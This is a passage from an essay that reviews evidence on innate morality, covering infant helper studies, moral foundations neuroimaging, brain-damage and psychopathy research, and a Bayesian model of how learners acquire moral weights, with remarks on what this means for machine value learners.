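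Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded with experiments that compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked towards the top of the hill. Infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber's gaze, not on the bouncing. On this reading, Scarf's infants had less reason to think that the climber wanted to go up, and so to see the upward push as help.

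### A replication in 37 laboratories

Other laboratories had trouble getting the same results. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice repeated a related show in which a puppet struggles to open a box. In the original, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt reproduced the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed 14- to 16-month-olds animated videos of the hill show, following detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the infants, 16 out of 32, reached for the helper.

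Small studies like these can miss a real effect, so ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant experiments, ran a much larger test. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), which Hamlin co-authored, reports the results of this project, ManyBabies 4. The researchers fixed their methods and analysis in advance. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 in the analysis.

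In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a non-social control, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from 50% or from each other. With roughly 300 infants in the social condition, chance could shift the result by about six percentage points either way. A slight preference for helpers is therefore possible, but the result rules out anything close to the 2007 experiment, in which 26 out of 28 infants chose the helper, at least with this version of the show. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

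*Are babies moral blank slates?* (Reinecke, 2025) notes that ManyBabies 4 used video, while the infants in 2007 watched a live show. Defenders of the original finding can point to this difference, since babies may follow a live show better. But video alone is unlikely to explain the failure to replicate, because some later studies that found a preference for helpers also used screens.

The exclusions are a more serious worry, because the researchers left out 44% of the infants they tested. If the procedure was too demanding for so many infants, some of those who stayed in the analysis may not have followed the story either. In that case, infants who had watched until they habituated should have chosen the helper more often than the rest. But habituation made no reliable difference across both conditions. The paper at first seemed to report an effect, with 53.29% of habituated infants choosing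 the helper or the upward pusher, compared with 49.21% of the rest. In a *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), the researchers explained that the reported effect came from the non-social condition.

Age differences do not explain why the new study failed to reproduce the 2007 result, since it covered both of the original age groups. The preference could still develop after 10.5 months, although the 15-month-olds in Schlingloff's small study showed no sign of it.

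### Five-day-old babies

A few months after ManyBabies 4, *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reported a positive result from much younger infants. The researchers tested 90 newborns, five days old on average, in a hospital in Catania, Italy. Each baby sat on a parent's lap, 30 centimetres from a screen, while two short animations of grey, faceless balls played side by side. They measured how long the baby looked at each animation during two trials of up to a minute.

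In the first experiment, one ball either approached another or backed away from it. In the second, a ball tried twice to climb a slope and slid back, and another ball then pushed it to the top or the bottom. In the controls, the ball acted on was inert, while the other ball moved exactly as before. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering videos with a new group of babies.

| Experiment | Looking at approach or helping | Looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
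|---|---|---|---|
| 1: approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 1: control with inert ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| 2: helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| 2: control with inert ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| 3: helping and hindering again | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

These babies had almost no chance to learn the difference. A fetus can learn sounds and tastes, but not what helping looks like. People had approached the newborns many times, but the results were sometimes pleasant, like a cuddle, and sometimes painful, like a heel prick. The argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus is therefore far stronger for this narrow ability in newborns than it is for three-year-olds.

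It is less clear what the ability is. The controls show that the babies were not simply attracted to upward pushing. But in the helping video the first ball tries to go up and then goes up, while in the hindering video it tries to go up and then goes down. A baby that prefers matching movements would look longer at helping, and would see no such match in the controls, where the inert ball never tries to climb. Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns may be responding to how well the two agents' actions match, which is a social feature but not a moral one. The first experiment fits this explanation, because approaching someone has no moral value in itself, yet it held the babies' attention about as well as helping did.

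The results also have some weaknesses. In the second experiment, the babies looked longer at helping only in the first trial, and in the first trial of the control they looked longer at the "hindering" video. The third experiment, a preregistered replication, gave a clear result, but the researchers could not repeat the control because the lead author moved to another university and lost access to newborns. All the babies were white and Italian.

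The safest conclusion from a difference in looking time, even a solid one, is that newborns distinguish the two kinds of event and that one of them attracts more of their attention. It would not show that newborns like helpers, because researchers interpret long looks differently depending on the experiment. They treat a longer look as a preference in the newborn study, but as surprise in experiments on expectations, where they infer that the infant expected the other event. Controls can make one interpretation more plausible, but a newborn cannot confirm it by reaching for a toy. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, Hamlin, who co-led the newborn study, says that the study makes it more likely that morality is innate but does not settle the question.

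### What infants conclude about a helper

An infant that prefers a helper might think the helper is kind, or it might think the helper likes the climber. The second belief is about a relationship and implies little about how the helper would treat anyone else. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in four experiments, each with 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months.

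The infants first saw one character help a yellow ball push a boulder uphill and another character hinder it. In a new scene, a wall blocked the ball's path, and either the helper or the hinderer moved the wall away. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds on average when the hinderer helped and 17.2 seconds when the helper did, which suggests they expected the helper to go on helping. In the second experiment, a new character needed the wall moved. The averages were 19.4 and 19.6 seconds, so the infants seemed to have no expectation about who would help a stranger.

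That null result could also mean that the new character confused the infants. In the third experiment, the helper had to choose between its old partner and a stranger, and infants again showed no clear expectation. In the fourth, a helper assisted three characters equally often, but chose B over A and C over B when two needed help at once. The infants then saw it choose between A and C, a pair they had never seen together. Pepe and colleagues conclude from this experiment that infants can infer how much a helper cares about each partner. Knowing only that the helper was kind would not have let an infant predict the choice.

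*Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026) comes closer to finding a belief about character. Infants of 12 to 24 months watched a cartoon in which an aggressor chased and hit a victim until a protector stepped in. One of these characters then divided four strawberries between two strangers, either two each or three and one. Because the recipients were strangers, the infants could not be relying on an existing relationship. In the first experiment, the 160 infants expected protectors and victims to share equally and aggressors to share unequally. They had no clear expectation about a bystander who avoided the fight.

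The second experiment, with 96 infants, confirmed the result for protectors, but infants no longer showed a significant expectation about aggressors. Infants with siblings and experience of daycare distinguished the roles more sharply, which suggests that social experience contributes to the ability, though this analysis was exploratory. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since hitting someone may reveal more about character than blocking a path does. Together they suggest that infants sometimes form general expectations about how a character will behave, though not from every helpful act.

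Real people are also less consistent than puppets. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested 141 infants over Zoom with recorded shows in which a puppet lost its ball and another puppet returned it or took it away. When the puppets behaved consistently, infants looked more at the helper. This makes it less likely that ManyBabies 4 failed to find a preference for helpers because it used video. However, the infants in this study were slightly older than those in ManyBabies 4, the story was different, and the study measured looking instead of reaching.

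Woo and colleagues then had puppets act out of character in one of five acts. When the odd act came last, infants preferred the more helpful puppet in one planned analysis but not in others. They did not look longer at the odd act, so they may have missed it and judged the puppets by their earlier acts. When the odd act came first, they showed no preference. Woo and colleagues also point out that infants still favour helpers on average across the published studies, including the failures. Those averages are probably too high, because studies that find no preference are harder to publish, but they suggest that infants have some preference in some settings.

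None of these experiments directly tests for moral judgment. Expecting a protector to share equally is a prediction, and people predict that a dropped cup will fall without thinking it ought to. Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, argue for an early concept of justice, but they accept that preferences and expectations need not involve a sense of obligation. Their best evidence for a sense of obligation comes from studies of praise and blame. In one, 15-month-olds who heard praise looked longer at a character that had shared unfairly, perhaps because the praise did not fit, but when they heard scolding they showed no reliable preference for either character. The evidence for moral judgment in infancy is therefore suggestive at best.

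### What would help a learner

An attentional bias towards helping would give a learner more useful data, and such innate detectors could guide its later learning. But the learner could not work out which outcomes are good from attention alone. Someone who watches every rescue closely may want to help or to learn how to interfere. A machine with only this bias would be no better at telling the cake-eater's values from their exact opposite.

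A preference for helpers does give a learner a direction, because it ranks getting what one wants above being stopped. But to see the push as help, an infant must first assume that the climber wants to reach the top and is failing. A machine that took behaviour at face value might see the climber keep sliding back and conclude that it likes the bottom of the hill. A value learner needs this kind of assumption about goals and mistakes. The assumption has no moral content, but it may matter for morality later on. Surian and colleagues describe a study in which children who had passed a test of understanding goals at seven months were better, at five years, at judging people by their intentions.

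Of the abilities that these experiments have looked for, an understanding of goals combined with a mild preference for helpers would probably be the most useful start for a learner, but it would not be safe by itself. Someone who holds a ladder for a burglar is also a helper, and the learner would need moral judgment to see why this help is wrong. Researchers have not shown that infants have such judgment, so an engineer who built it in could not claim to be copying them. The learner would also have to cope with people who are kind on most days and cruel on others. General statistical learning can do this by weighing all the evidence, but 11-month-olds apparently find it difficult.

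## Looking for moral modules in the brain

Even if infants did make moral judgments, that would not show whether a dedicated mechanism produces them. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism by scanning people's brains while they judge wrongdoing, and by studying people whose moral judgment seems impaired. Many of the scanning studies test moral foundations theory, the best-known claim that the mind contains several moral modules.

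### Moral foundations theory

Haidt and Joseph set out an early version of the theory in *Intuitive ethics* (2004). They compared five works on morality: two about what cultures share, two about how they differ and one about other primates. They listed the social situations that, according to these works, people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity because many societies have moral rules about food, sex and corpses that have little to do with how people treat each other.

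They suggest that each of these concerns may have its own module, which takes in someone's conduct and produces a quick feeling of approval or disapproval. They define an evolved module as a processing system for problems or opportunities that a species met over many generations. This is closer to Barrett and Kurzban's definition than to Fodor's, though Haidt and Joseph also describe modules as fast and automatic. They distinguish the things a module evolved to respond to from the things that now set it off:

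| Module | Original triggers | Modern triggers | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Distress in one's own children | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Compassion |
| Hierarchy | Size, strength, domination, protection | Bosses, gods | Respect, resentment |
| Reciprocity | Cheating or cooperation in joint ventures | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, guilt, gratitude |
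| Purity | Diseased people, waste products | Taboo ideas, such as racism | Disgust |

Later versions of the theory divide these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (the former purity), and add liberty.

Haidt and Joseph mostly use "innate" to mean that people are prepared to learn something, not that they know it at birth. Humans are born with few fears, but they learn to fear snakes far more easily than flowers. Haidt and Joseph propose that children similarly find it easy to learn moral reactions to suffering or cheating, which their culture then turns into particular virtues. The survey of five works shows only that these concerns are widespread, not that people are innately prepared to learn them. Haidt and Joseph themselves describe the rival explanation, that all cultures have to raise children, share resources and settle disputes, and so often arrive at similar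 solutions.

The theory's developers have since made modules optional. *Under- and Overspecification in Moral Foundation Theory* (Braicovich, 2022) quotes their 2013 statement that accepting the theory only requires accepting a "first draft of the moral mind, organized in advance of experience". On this view, genes shape this draft in the brain, beginning in the womb, and experience revises it. This is a much weaker claim than that each foundation has a module. A brain could be organised before experience so that children pay attention to crying, without containing any mechanism that deals only with morality.

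### Suhler and Churchland's objection

The philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland (2011) objected that biology hardly constrains the theory. As Braicovich summarises it, the theory's defenders had not explained how the brain produces the proposed intuitions, how they develop in children, or which genes are involved. Without such constraints, a theorist could call almost any widespread moral concern an innate foundation.

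Haidt and Joseph replied that this demanded too much. Braicovich agrees with them about genes, since no theory of innate mental content could currently meet that demand. Psychologists accept that people are prepared to fear snakes, for example, without being able to list the genes responsible. But Braicovich thinks the theory must at least be consistent with what neuroscientists have found, and that its defenders have not shown that it is.

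Braicovich also asks how the triggers work. A foul smell can cause disgust without much thought, but the supposed original trigger for loyalty is anything that reveals who is a team player and who is a traitor, and it is hard to see what simple pattern a brain could detect there. The theory's developers also do not explain how disgust spreads from waste products to racism. If people have to notice a similarity between the two, this takes sophisticated thought, which fits badly with the claim that most of the foundations are older than the human species. *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development* similarly objects that the theory's developers want to discuss how moral knowledge is innate but do not explain it.

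Haidt and Joseph's reply is a better defense of preparedness than of modules. Psychologists can test preparedness by comparing how easily people learn different norms, without knowing anything about the brain. But to show that the mind contains separate modules, they need evidence about the mechanisms themselves.

### The search for a single moral region

The earliest imaging studies looked for one region dedicated to morality. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a rough sign of neural activity. *Where in the brain is morality?* (Young and Dungan, 2012) describes an experiment in which people read moral statements such as "We break the law when necessary" and neutral ones such as "Stones are made of water". In this and similar studies, moral material produced more activity than neutral material in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower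 middle part of the frontal lobes.

But this area is involved in emotion generally. Other areas that responded are involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Even when researchers tried to match the moral and non-moral material for emotional and social content, they mostly found activity in emotional and social areas.

Young and Dungan argue that a truly moral region would have to handle all moral judgments, from those about violence to those about disloyalty, and nothing else. They conclude that researchers have not found even a candidate. Research on face recognition has at least produced one, the fusiform face area. Moral foundations theory does not require a single region for all moral judgments, because each of its modules would need to handle just one kind of wrong.

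Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011), in *Is Morality Unified?*, directly compared different kinds of wrongdoing. They scanned 38 adults who read stories about physical harm, dishonesty, sexually disgusting acts and morally neutral events, and judged after each one whether the act was wrong. The researchers chose acts that 30% to 70% of people in pilot tests had condemned, so that they could also compare acts participants judged wrong with acts participants judged acceptable.

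Stories about harmful acts that people condemned produced more activity than neutral stories in brain areas associated with understanding actions. Stories about dishonest acts did so in areas associated with theory of mind, and stories about disgusting acts in areas associated with emotion, including the amygdala. Only one small region, in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, responded to all three. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that people judged not wrong, so its activity does not seem to represent wrongness. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that it helps people evaluate others in ambiguous situations.

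This result is weaker evidence against a single moral region than it first appears, because participants answered the moral question after the neutral stories too. If a moral faculty were equally active for every story, subtracting the activity for neutral stories would cancel out its activity.

The result doesn't support separate moral modules either, because the three networks correspond to what the stories were about. A story about a punch describes an action whether or not the punch was wrong. Within each kind of story, Parkinson and colleagues found no reliable difference in brain activity between acts people condemned and acts they accepted, though they say they had too little data to detect a subtle one.

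### Scanning the foundations

In *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022) tested the theory's own categories. They scanned 27 people who had six seconds to read each of 120 one-sentence vignettes and rate how wrong the act was. There were 15 vignettes for each of eight categories: authority, loyalty, sanctity, fairness, liberty, physical harm, emotional harm, and breaches of non-moral social norms.

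The researchers then looked for uncorrelated patterns of activity across the whole brain that varied with the category. They found two reliable patterns, whereas the best result for moral foundations theory would have been one for each foundation. The first mainly separated breaches of social norms from moral violations, and the second separated physical harm from loyalty, fairness and social norms. By their criterion, only sanctity, loyalty, physical harm and fairness were distinct. Authority did not resemble loyalty and sanctity, although the theory classes all three as concerns about holding a group together.

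Khoudary and colleagues call this partial evidence for modules in the brain. They say finding no distinct patterns would not have been evidence against the theory, because the theory is about the mind, not the layout of the brain. But by Bayes' rule, if finding the patterns makes the theory more probable, failing to find them must make it less probable, even if only slightly.

*Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study, which scanned 64 people and found a clearer separation. Moral violations of every kind engaged areas involved in theory of mind more than breaches of convention did. But each foundation also had its own pattern of activity across the cortex, and a machine-learning program could use these patterns to identify which foundation a person was judging. In UC Santa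 Barbara's account of the study, Hopp concludes that treating morality as one thing and treating it as many are not necessarily incompatible.

In *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations* (2025), Hopp, Youk and colleagues looked for what moral judgments have in common. They combined brain scans of 151 people from California, North Carolina and Amsterdam. They trained a model on 64 of them to predict from brain activity how wrong a person would rate each act on a four-point scale. They then tested it on the others, using each person's brain responses to the acts they had rated most and least wrong. In each of the three remaining groups, the model told the two apart at least 90% of the time.

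The common model relied on activity spread over many regions. Its output had a correlation of only 0.04 with people's ratings of negative and neutral pictures, so it was not simply measuring bad feelings. It also did better than models trained on one foundation each. For fairness violations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.90 with people's ratings, compared with 0.62 for the fairness model. For authority, the figures were 0.85 and −0.03. The comparison slightly favors the common model, because it could learn from the vignettes for every foundation.

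The common model may not track wrongness very finely. Hopp and colleagues also averaged its output for each vignette across people. In the two groups of 30, this average rose reliably with wrongness only within the sanctity foundation. Some of the model's success may come from distinguishing kinds of vignette, such as serious violations and trivial breaches of convention. But each foundation had too few vignettes for a strong test.

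The last three studies also overlap in their participants. The 27 people from North Carolina match Khoudary's sample in number, sex and age, and the 64 people used to train the model are apparently those from the 2023 study. The separate patterns and the common one therefore seem to come largely from the same brains. Both findings can be true, just as one program could identify the speaker in a voice recording while another measured how loudly they were speaking.

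### Why decoding a category does not reveal a module

A program that identifies which foundation a person is judging can use any consistent difference between the vignettes. Sanctity vignettes tend to describe bodies and fairness vignettes tend to describe cheating, so people imagine different things as they read. In Khoudary's study, violations of sanctity and both kinds of harm also aroused stronger emotions on average than the other violations. A reviewer of that study pointed out that the same analysis might distinguish between car models, for which people have no evolved modules.

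A distinctive pattern also does not have to come from a dedicated mechanism. The sanctity pattern may be a distinctive combination of activity in regions that each have many functions unrelated to sanctity, or to morality in general.

A better test would keep the subject matter the same and vary only whether the act is wrong. For example, people could read about a surgeon cutting a patient who has consented and about a surgeon cutting one who has refused. If a program that learned to detect wrongness from such pairs could also detect it in other harms but not in theft or betrayal, that would be better evidence of a module for harm. Parkinson's comparison of condemned and accepted acts came closest to this test but showed no effect.

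Scans of adults are also weak evidence about what is innate, as Khoudary and colleagues acknowledge. A specialised brain area can develop through schooling, as the area for written words does. Hopp's 2023 study found that the brain's response to moral violations varied with political orientation. Learning could explain that variation, but so could moral foundations theory, which predicts that culture will modify innate moral structure.

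A failure to find a module with fMRI also does not prove that there isn't one. Each measurement averages over many thousands of neurons, so it could miss neighboring neurons with different functions. To find out whether a mechanism can fail on its own, researchers have to study people with impairments.

### Damage to the brain

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) ask whether some kinds of brain damage disrupt moral competence but leave other forms of reasoning intact. A patient with such damage would be comparable to Monsieur C., who lost only the ability to read.

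The search for moral modules has focused most on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Their general intelligence is largely intact, but they show less emotion and empathy than before the damage. Young and Dungan report that, in two independent studies, these patients were more likely than other people to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. People with frontotemporal dementia, which also blunts emotion, gave similar answers.

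These patients retain some moral judgment. In one of the two studies, Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that six patients with this damage answered normally when a dilemma was impersonal, as in the switch case, and condemned personal harms that had no good justification. Their answers differed from other people's only when a personal harm would bring about a greater good.

A later study found that patients with this damage judged attempted harms, such as failed murders, more leniently than other people did. They even judged them more leniently than they judged accidents that hurt someone. This part of the brain does not seem to be needed for working out what someone intends, so Young and Dungan suggest that the patients know the agent meant to kill but do not react emotionally to that knowledge, and therefore judge by the harmless outcome.

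Young and Dungan conclude that such deficits come from impaired emotional processing rather than impaired general cognition. Intact intelligence would not by itself rule out the loss of a moral module. But these patients' emotions are also blunted outside moral matters, and a general loss of emotion can explain their answers without a moral module.

Prefrontal damage has wider effects when it happens in infancy. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered it before the age of 16 months. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral problems at a childish level. They are perhaps the closest known cases to a loss of morality with the intellect spared.

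However, both patients did badly at a gambling game that had no moral content, and they failed to learn from punishment. A child who cannot learn from punishment will miss a great deal of moral teaching. The patients may therefore have lost a general ability used to learn morality, rather than a moral module.

Researchers can also briefly disrupt a healthy brain. Young and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the ear, while people made moral judgments. The participants gave less weight to intentions and more to outcomes, and so became more lenient about attempted harms. But the same area responds when people explain or predict ordinary behaviour. It may well be specialised for theory of mind rather than morality, as Young and Dungan argue. Even that is disputed, because nearby areas respond to many kinds of unexpected events.

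### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

Psychopathic offenders can be intelligent and know the law, yet harm people without remorse. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that they lack a violence inhibition mechanism. He based the idea on animals that stop attacking when their opponent submits. According to Blair, signs of distress such as crying activate a similar mechanism in humans, which makes a person stop what they are doing.

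Blair used this mechanism to explain how children learn to tell moral rules from conventions. A child who hits others and sees them cry comes to associate hitting with the unpleasant reaction, until just thinking about hitting produces it. Talking in class doesn't make anyone cry, so the child sees it as wrong only because a rule forbids it. If psychopaths lack the mechanism, they should think of hitting the same way they think of talking in class.

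The usual test is the moral/conventional task that Dwyer relied on. To pass, people must judge that only the moral offences would still be wrong without a rule. Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in secure hospitals. The psychopaths tended to fail because they said that breaches of convention would also be wrong without a rule. Blair had predicted the opposite error, that they would treat moral offences as conventional. He suggested that they were trying to show they had reformed. If so, their answers are weak evidence of whether they could tell the two kinds of offence apart.

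Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a test on which they could not look good by condemning everything. They told the prisoners that people had rated half of the acts on a list as wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked the prisoners to identify those acts. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ.

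This failure to replicate Blair's result is good evidence that psychopathic offenders can know what other people consider immoral. It does not show that they agree, because someone can learn what others condemn without condemning it themselves. Blair's theory might still be right about what psychopaths feel, even if they know more than it predicts.

The task may not be a good measure of moral competence in any case. Kelly and Stich argue that its results depend on textbook examples. They and their colleagues found that many people who condemned whipping a sailor today accepted it on a ship 300 years ago. By the standards of the task, these people were treating whipping as conventional. Shaun Nichols found that people often treat disgusting manners, such as spitting in a glass at dinner, as wrong even if the host allows them.

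Young and Dungan note that psychologists have struggled to say what makes a judgment specifically moral, and that there may be no clear boundary. This is also a problem for brain-scan studies, because researchers cannot identify a region that handles only moral judgments until they can say which judgments are moral.

Even if the violence inhibition mechanism exists, it would be specialised for distress, not morality. A child crying after a fall would activate it just as a victim of bullying would. Psychopathy is not a selective loss of morality either, because it usually also involves shallow emotions and impulsive behaviour.

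### Which kind of module survives

No known patient has lost moral judgment and kept everything else. This is weaker evidence against a moral module than a similar lack of cases would be against a reading module, because people notice at once when they can no longer read. Someone who could no longer tell right from wrong might not notice, and might be prosecuted rather than referred to a neurologist. Still, the candidates researchers have studied all have broader problems, and there is currently no good evidence for a moral module, meaning a specialised mechanism that can fail on its own.

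A nativist could argue that moral judgment draws on ordinary information about intention, cause and harm, but that a dedicated mechanism combines this information into a verdict. Young and Dungan reply that people also combine height and radius to judge volume, and nobody supposes that this requires a special faculty. They do not rule out the mechanism, but they see no need for it.

The looser, evolutionary sense of "module" fits moral cognition better. Disgust and the response to distress may well be specialised products of natural selection. But their original functions, avoiding disease and looking after children, are not moral in themselves, so the two responses are better described as drives that contribute to morality. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, likewise describe moral judgment as the product of several interacting and competing psychological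 systems.

Brain studies provide little evidence about whether there are moral modules in the sense associated with Chomsky, where a module is an innate body of information about one subject. Mikhail's rules could be stored in brain regions that do many other things, much as a computer can keep a legal code on the same disk as photographs. The search for modules in the brain therefore neither refutes nor supports the moral grammar hypothesis.

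People may also still be innately prepared to learn certain norms, which is all that moral foundations theory now requires. Such preparedness would give a value learner useful biases about what to pay attention to, without a separate moral part. If a machine's moral judgment were similarly distributed among general abilities, a fault in one could distort some verdicts and leave most others normal. Developers who tested the machine only on ordinary cases might miss the fault, just as talking with a patient about plain cruelty would not reveal that the patient excuses attempted murder.

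## A Bayesian learner with built-in moral concepts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a learner that starts with moral concepts but no moral rules. The model covers only how people weigh their own welfare against that of relatives, friends and strangers. The learner starts with a short list of relationships that might matter, such as kinship. It learns from other people's choices how much each relationship matters to them, then decides how much each should matter to itself.

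### A formula for caring about other people

In the model, Rᵢ is the welfare of person i in a given outcome. A completely selfish person ranks outcomes by Rᵢ alone. Anyone else ranks them by a utility that includes other people's welfare:

Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ)Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼRⱼ

The sum runs over everyone except i. γᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much i cares about others in general compared with i's own welfare, and αᵢⱼ is how much i cares about person j in particular. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a recursive utility calculus, because each person's utility depends on other people's utilities. Applying the formula again, with these new utilities in place of welfare, describes someone who also cares about the people their friends care about.

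A learner could never find out αᵢⱼ separately for every pair of people, so the model builds it up from general principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢₚ fₚ(i, j)

Here fₚ(i, j) is 1 if relationship p holds between i and j, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢₚ is how much that relationship matters to i, and φᵢⱼ is any personal feeling i has towards j, such as love or hatred. The five relationships are kinship, membership of the same group, common humanity, mutual help between two particular people (direct reciprocity) and membership of the same wider circle of cooperators (indirect reciprocity). A sixth principle, self, sets γᵢ, which is 1 minus the weight on self. The six weights add up to 1.

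Suppose a woman's weights are 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on her group and 0.1 on all people. Her sister, who belongs to the same group, gets an α of 0.6, and a foreign stranger gets 0.1. Her γ is also 0.6, so ten units of welfare for her sister are worth as much to her as nine for herself, while ten for the stranger are worth one and a half. From these few numbers, the learner can predict how she would treat people it has never observed her with.

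### Learning from one gift

The learner cannot see anyone's weights and has to infer them from choices. It assumes that people tend to choose the option with the higher utility, but sometimes don't. The model expresses this with a softmax rule:

P(a) = exp(β·EU(a)) / Σ exp(β·EU(a′))

EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The sum covers every available action a′. The strength β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when β = 0, make fewer mistakes as β grows, and make almost none when it is large.

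Suppose someone can either keep 4 units of welfare or give another person 6. Let w be the value this person puts on one unit of the other's welfare relative to one unit of their own, which is γα/(1 − γ) in the full formula. The learner considers three equally likely values of w and assumes β is 1. Keeping has a utility of 4 and giving has a utility of 6w.

| w | Utility of giving minus utility of keeping | Probability of giving | Learner's belief before | Belief after one gift |
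|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. The learner now puts the probability that the person will give again at 0.73, up from 0.39. If the person instead keeps the 4 units next time, the three beliefs become about 0.06, 0.62 and 0.33, because someone with a weight of 0.5 is the most likely to give once and keep once.

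No number of choices could change the odds in the cake-eater example, but one choice changes them a lot here because the model requires β to be positive. If β were −1, the person would tend to pick whatever they value less, and the same gift would make complete selfishness the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.54. Requiring a positive β excludes such people from the start, and is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a value learner needs.

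### People the learner has never observed

A gift is also evidence about the group the giver comes from. In the model, each person's list of weights, Wᵢ, comes from a normal distribution:

Wᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

Here μ is the list of average weights in the person's group, which amounts to the group's moral norm, and Σ describes how much members vary around it. The learner infers μ together with the individual weights. This makes the model hierarchical, since the learner also learns the prior for individuals.

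A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose the giver lives in a village that is equally likely to be generous or stingy. In a generous village, half the people have a weight of 1, a third have 0.5 and a sixth have 0. In a stingy village, the proportions for 1 and 0 are swapped. The probability that a random villager gives is then 0.53 in a generous village and 0.25 in a stingy one.

After one gift, the learner assigns a 68% probability to the village being generous. Its estimate of the chance of a gift from a villager it has never observed rises from 39% to 44%. If five different villagers each make one gift, the odds that the village is generous reach about 48 to 1, and the estimate for an unobserved villager rises to 53%. Five gifts from the same villager would bring the odds to only 3 to 1, because even a stingy village has some generous people and the learner may have met one of them.

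A learner can therefore know a group's norm well while knowing each member poorly, which psychologists call the blessing of abstraction. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes hierarchical models as an influential account of where people's priors come from. These models reduce what has to be innate, but a learner that infers norms still needs some prior over which norms are possible.

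### How the learner forms its own values

A learner can know what other people value without sharing their values. A con artist, for example, could make all of these inferences and use them to choose victims. The model therefore includes two meta-values, which are preferences about what values to have.

External alignment pulls the learner towards the values of the people it cares about. It chooses its own weights, wₚ, to make this quantity as large as possible:

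−Σᵢ αᵢ Σₚ (wₚ − wᵢₚ)²

αᵢ is how much the learner currently cares about person i, and the bracketed term is the difference between the learner's weight on a principle and that person's. A young learner may care only about a caregiver, through the feeling term φ, and so it adopts the caregiver's weights. If the caregiver puts a high weight on the group, the learner comes to care about the rest of the group and then takes on some of their values too.

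Internal alignment pulls the learner towards consistency between its principles and its feelings. The quantity to maximise is:

−Σᵢ [αᵢ − Σₚ wₚ fₚ(i)]²

The bracket is the gap between how much the learner cares about person i and how much its principles imply it should. Suppose that under its principles it values each foreigner at 0.1, and it then becomes fond of one of them, with a φ of 1. It now values this person at 1.1, so the gap is 1. It can narrow the gap by putting more weight on all people, but this also raises the value it places on every other foreigner. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, whose friendship with Jim, an escaped slave, conflicts with the racial values he grew up with.

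Neither meta-value favours values because they are good. A learner that admires a demagogue will copy the demagogue's weights, and one that comes to hate a member of some group may stop caring about the rest of that group.

### Simulated societies

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tried the model on a simulated society of 20 people, each with one relative, split into two groups. A learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 different decisions. In some, the actor could accept a loss so that someone else gained more, and in others, the actor chose which of two people would benefit. Most of the decisions came from the learner's own relatives and group, as they would for a child. The learner soon inferred these people's values accurately but stayed very unsure about the other group's.

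The simulated society then ran for many generations, each learning from the choices of the one before. At first everyone cared mainly about relatives and their own group. In each generation, some people also formed an attachment to someone besides their caregiver. When 5% did so and the attachments were random, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society shifted completely to impartial principles, but only after many generations. At 25%, these principles dominated after three generations.

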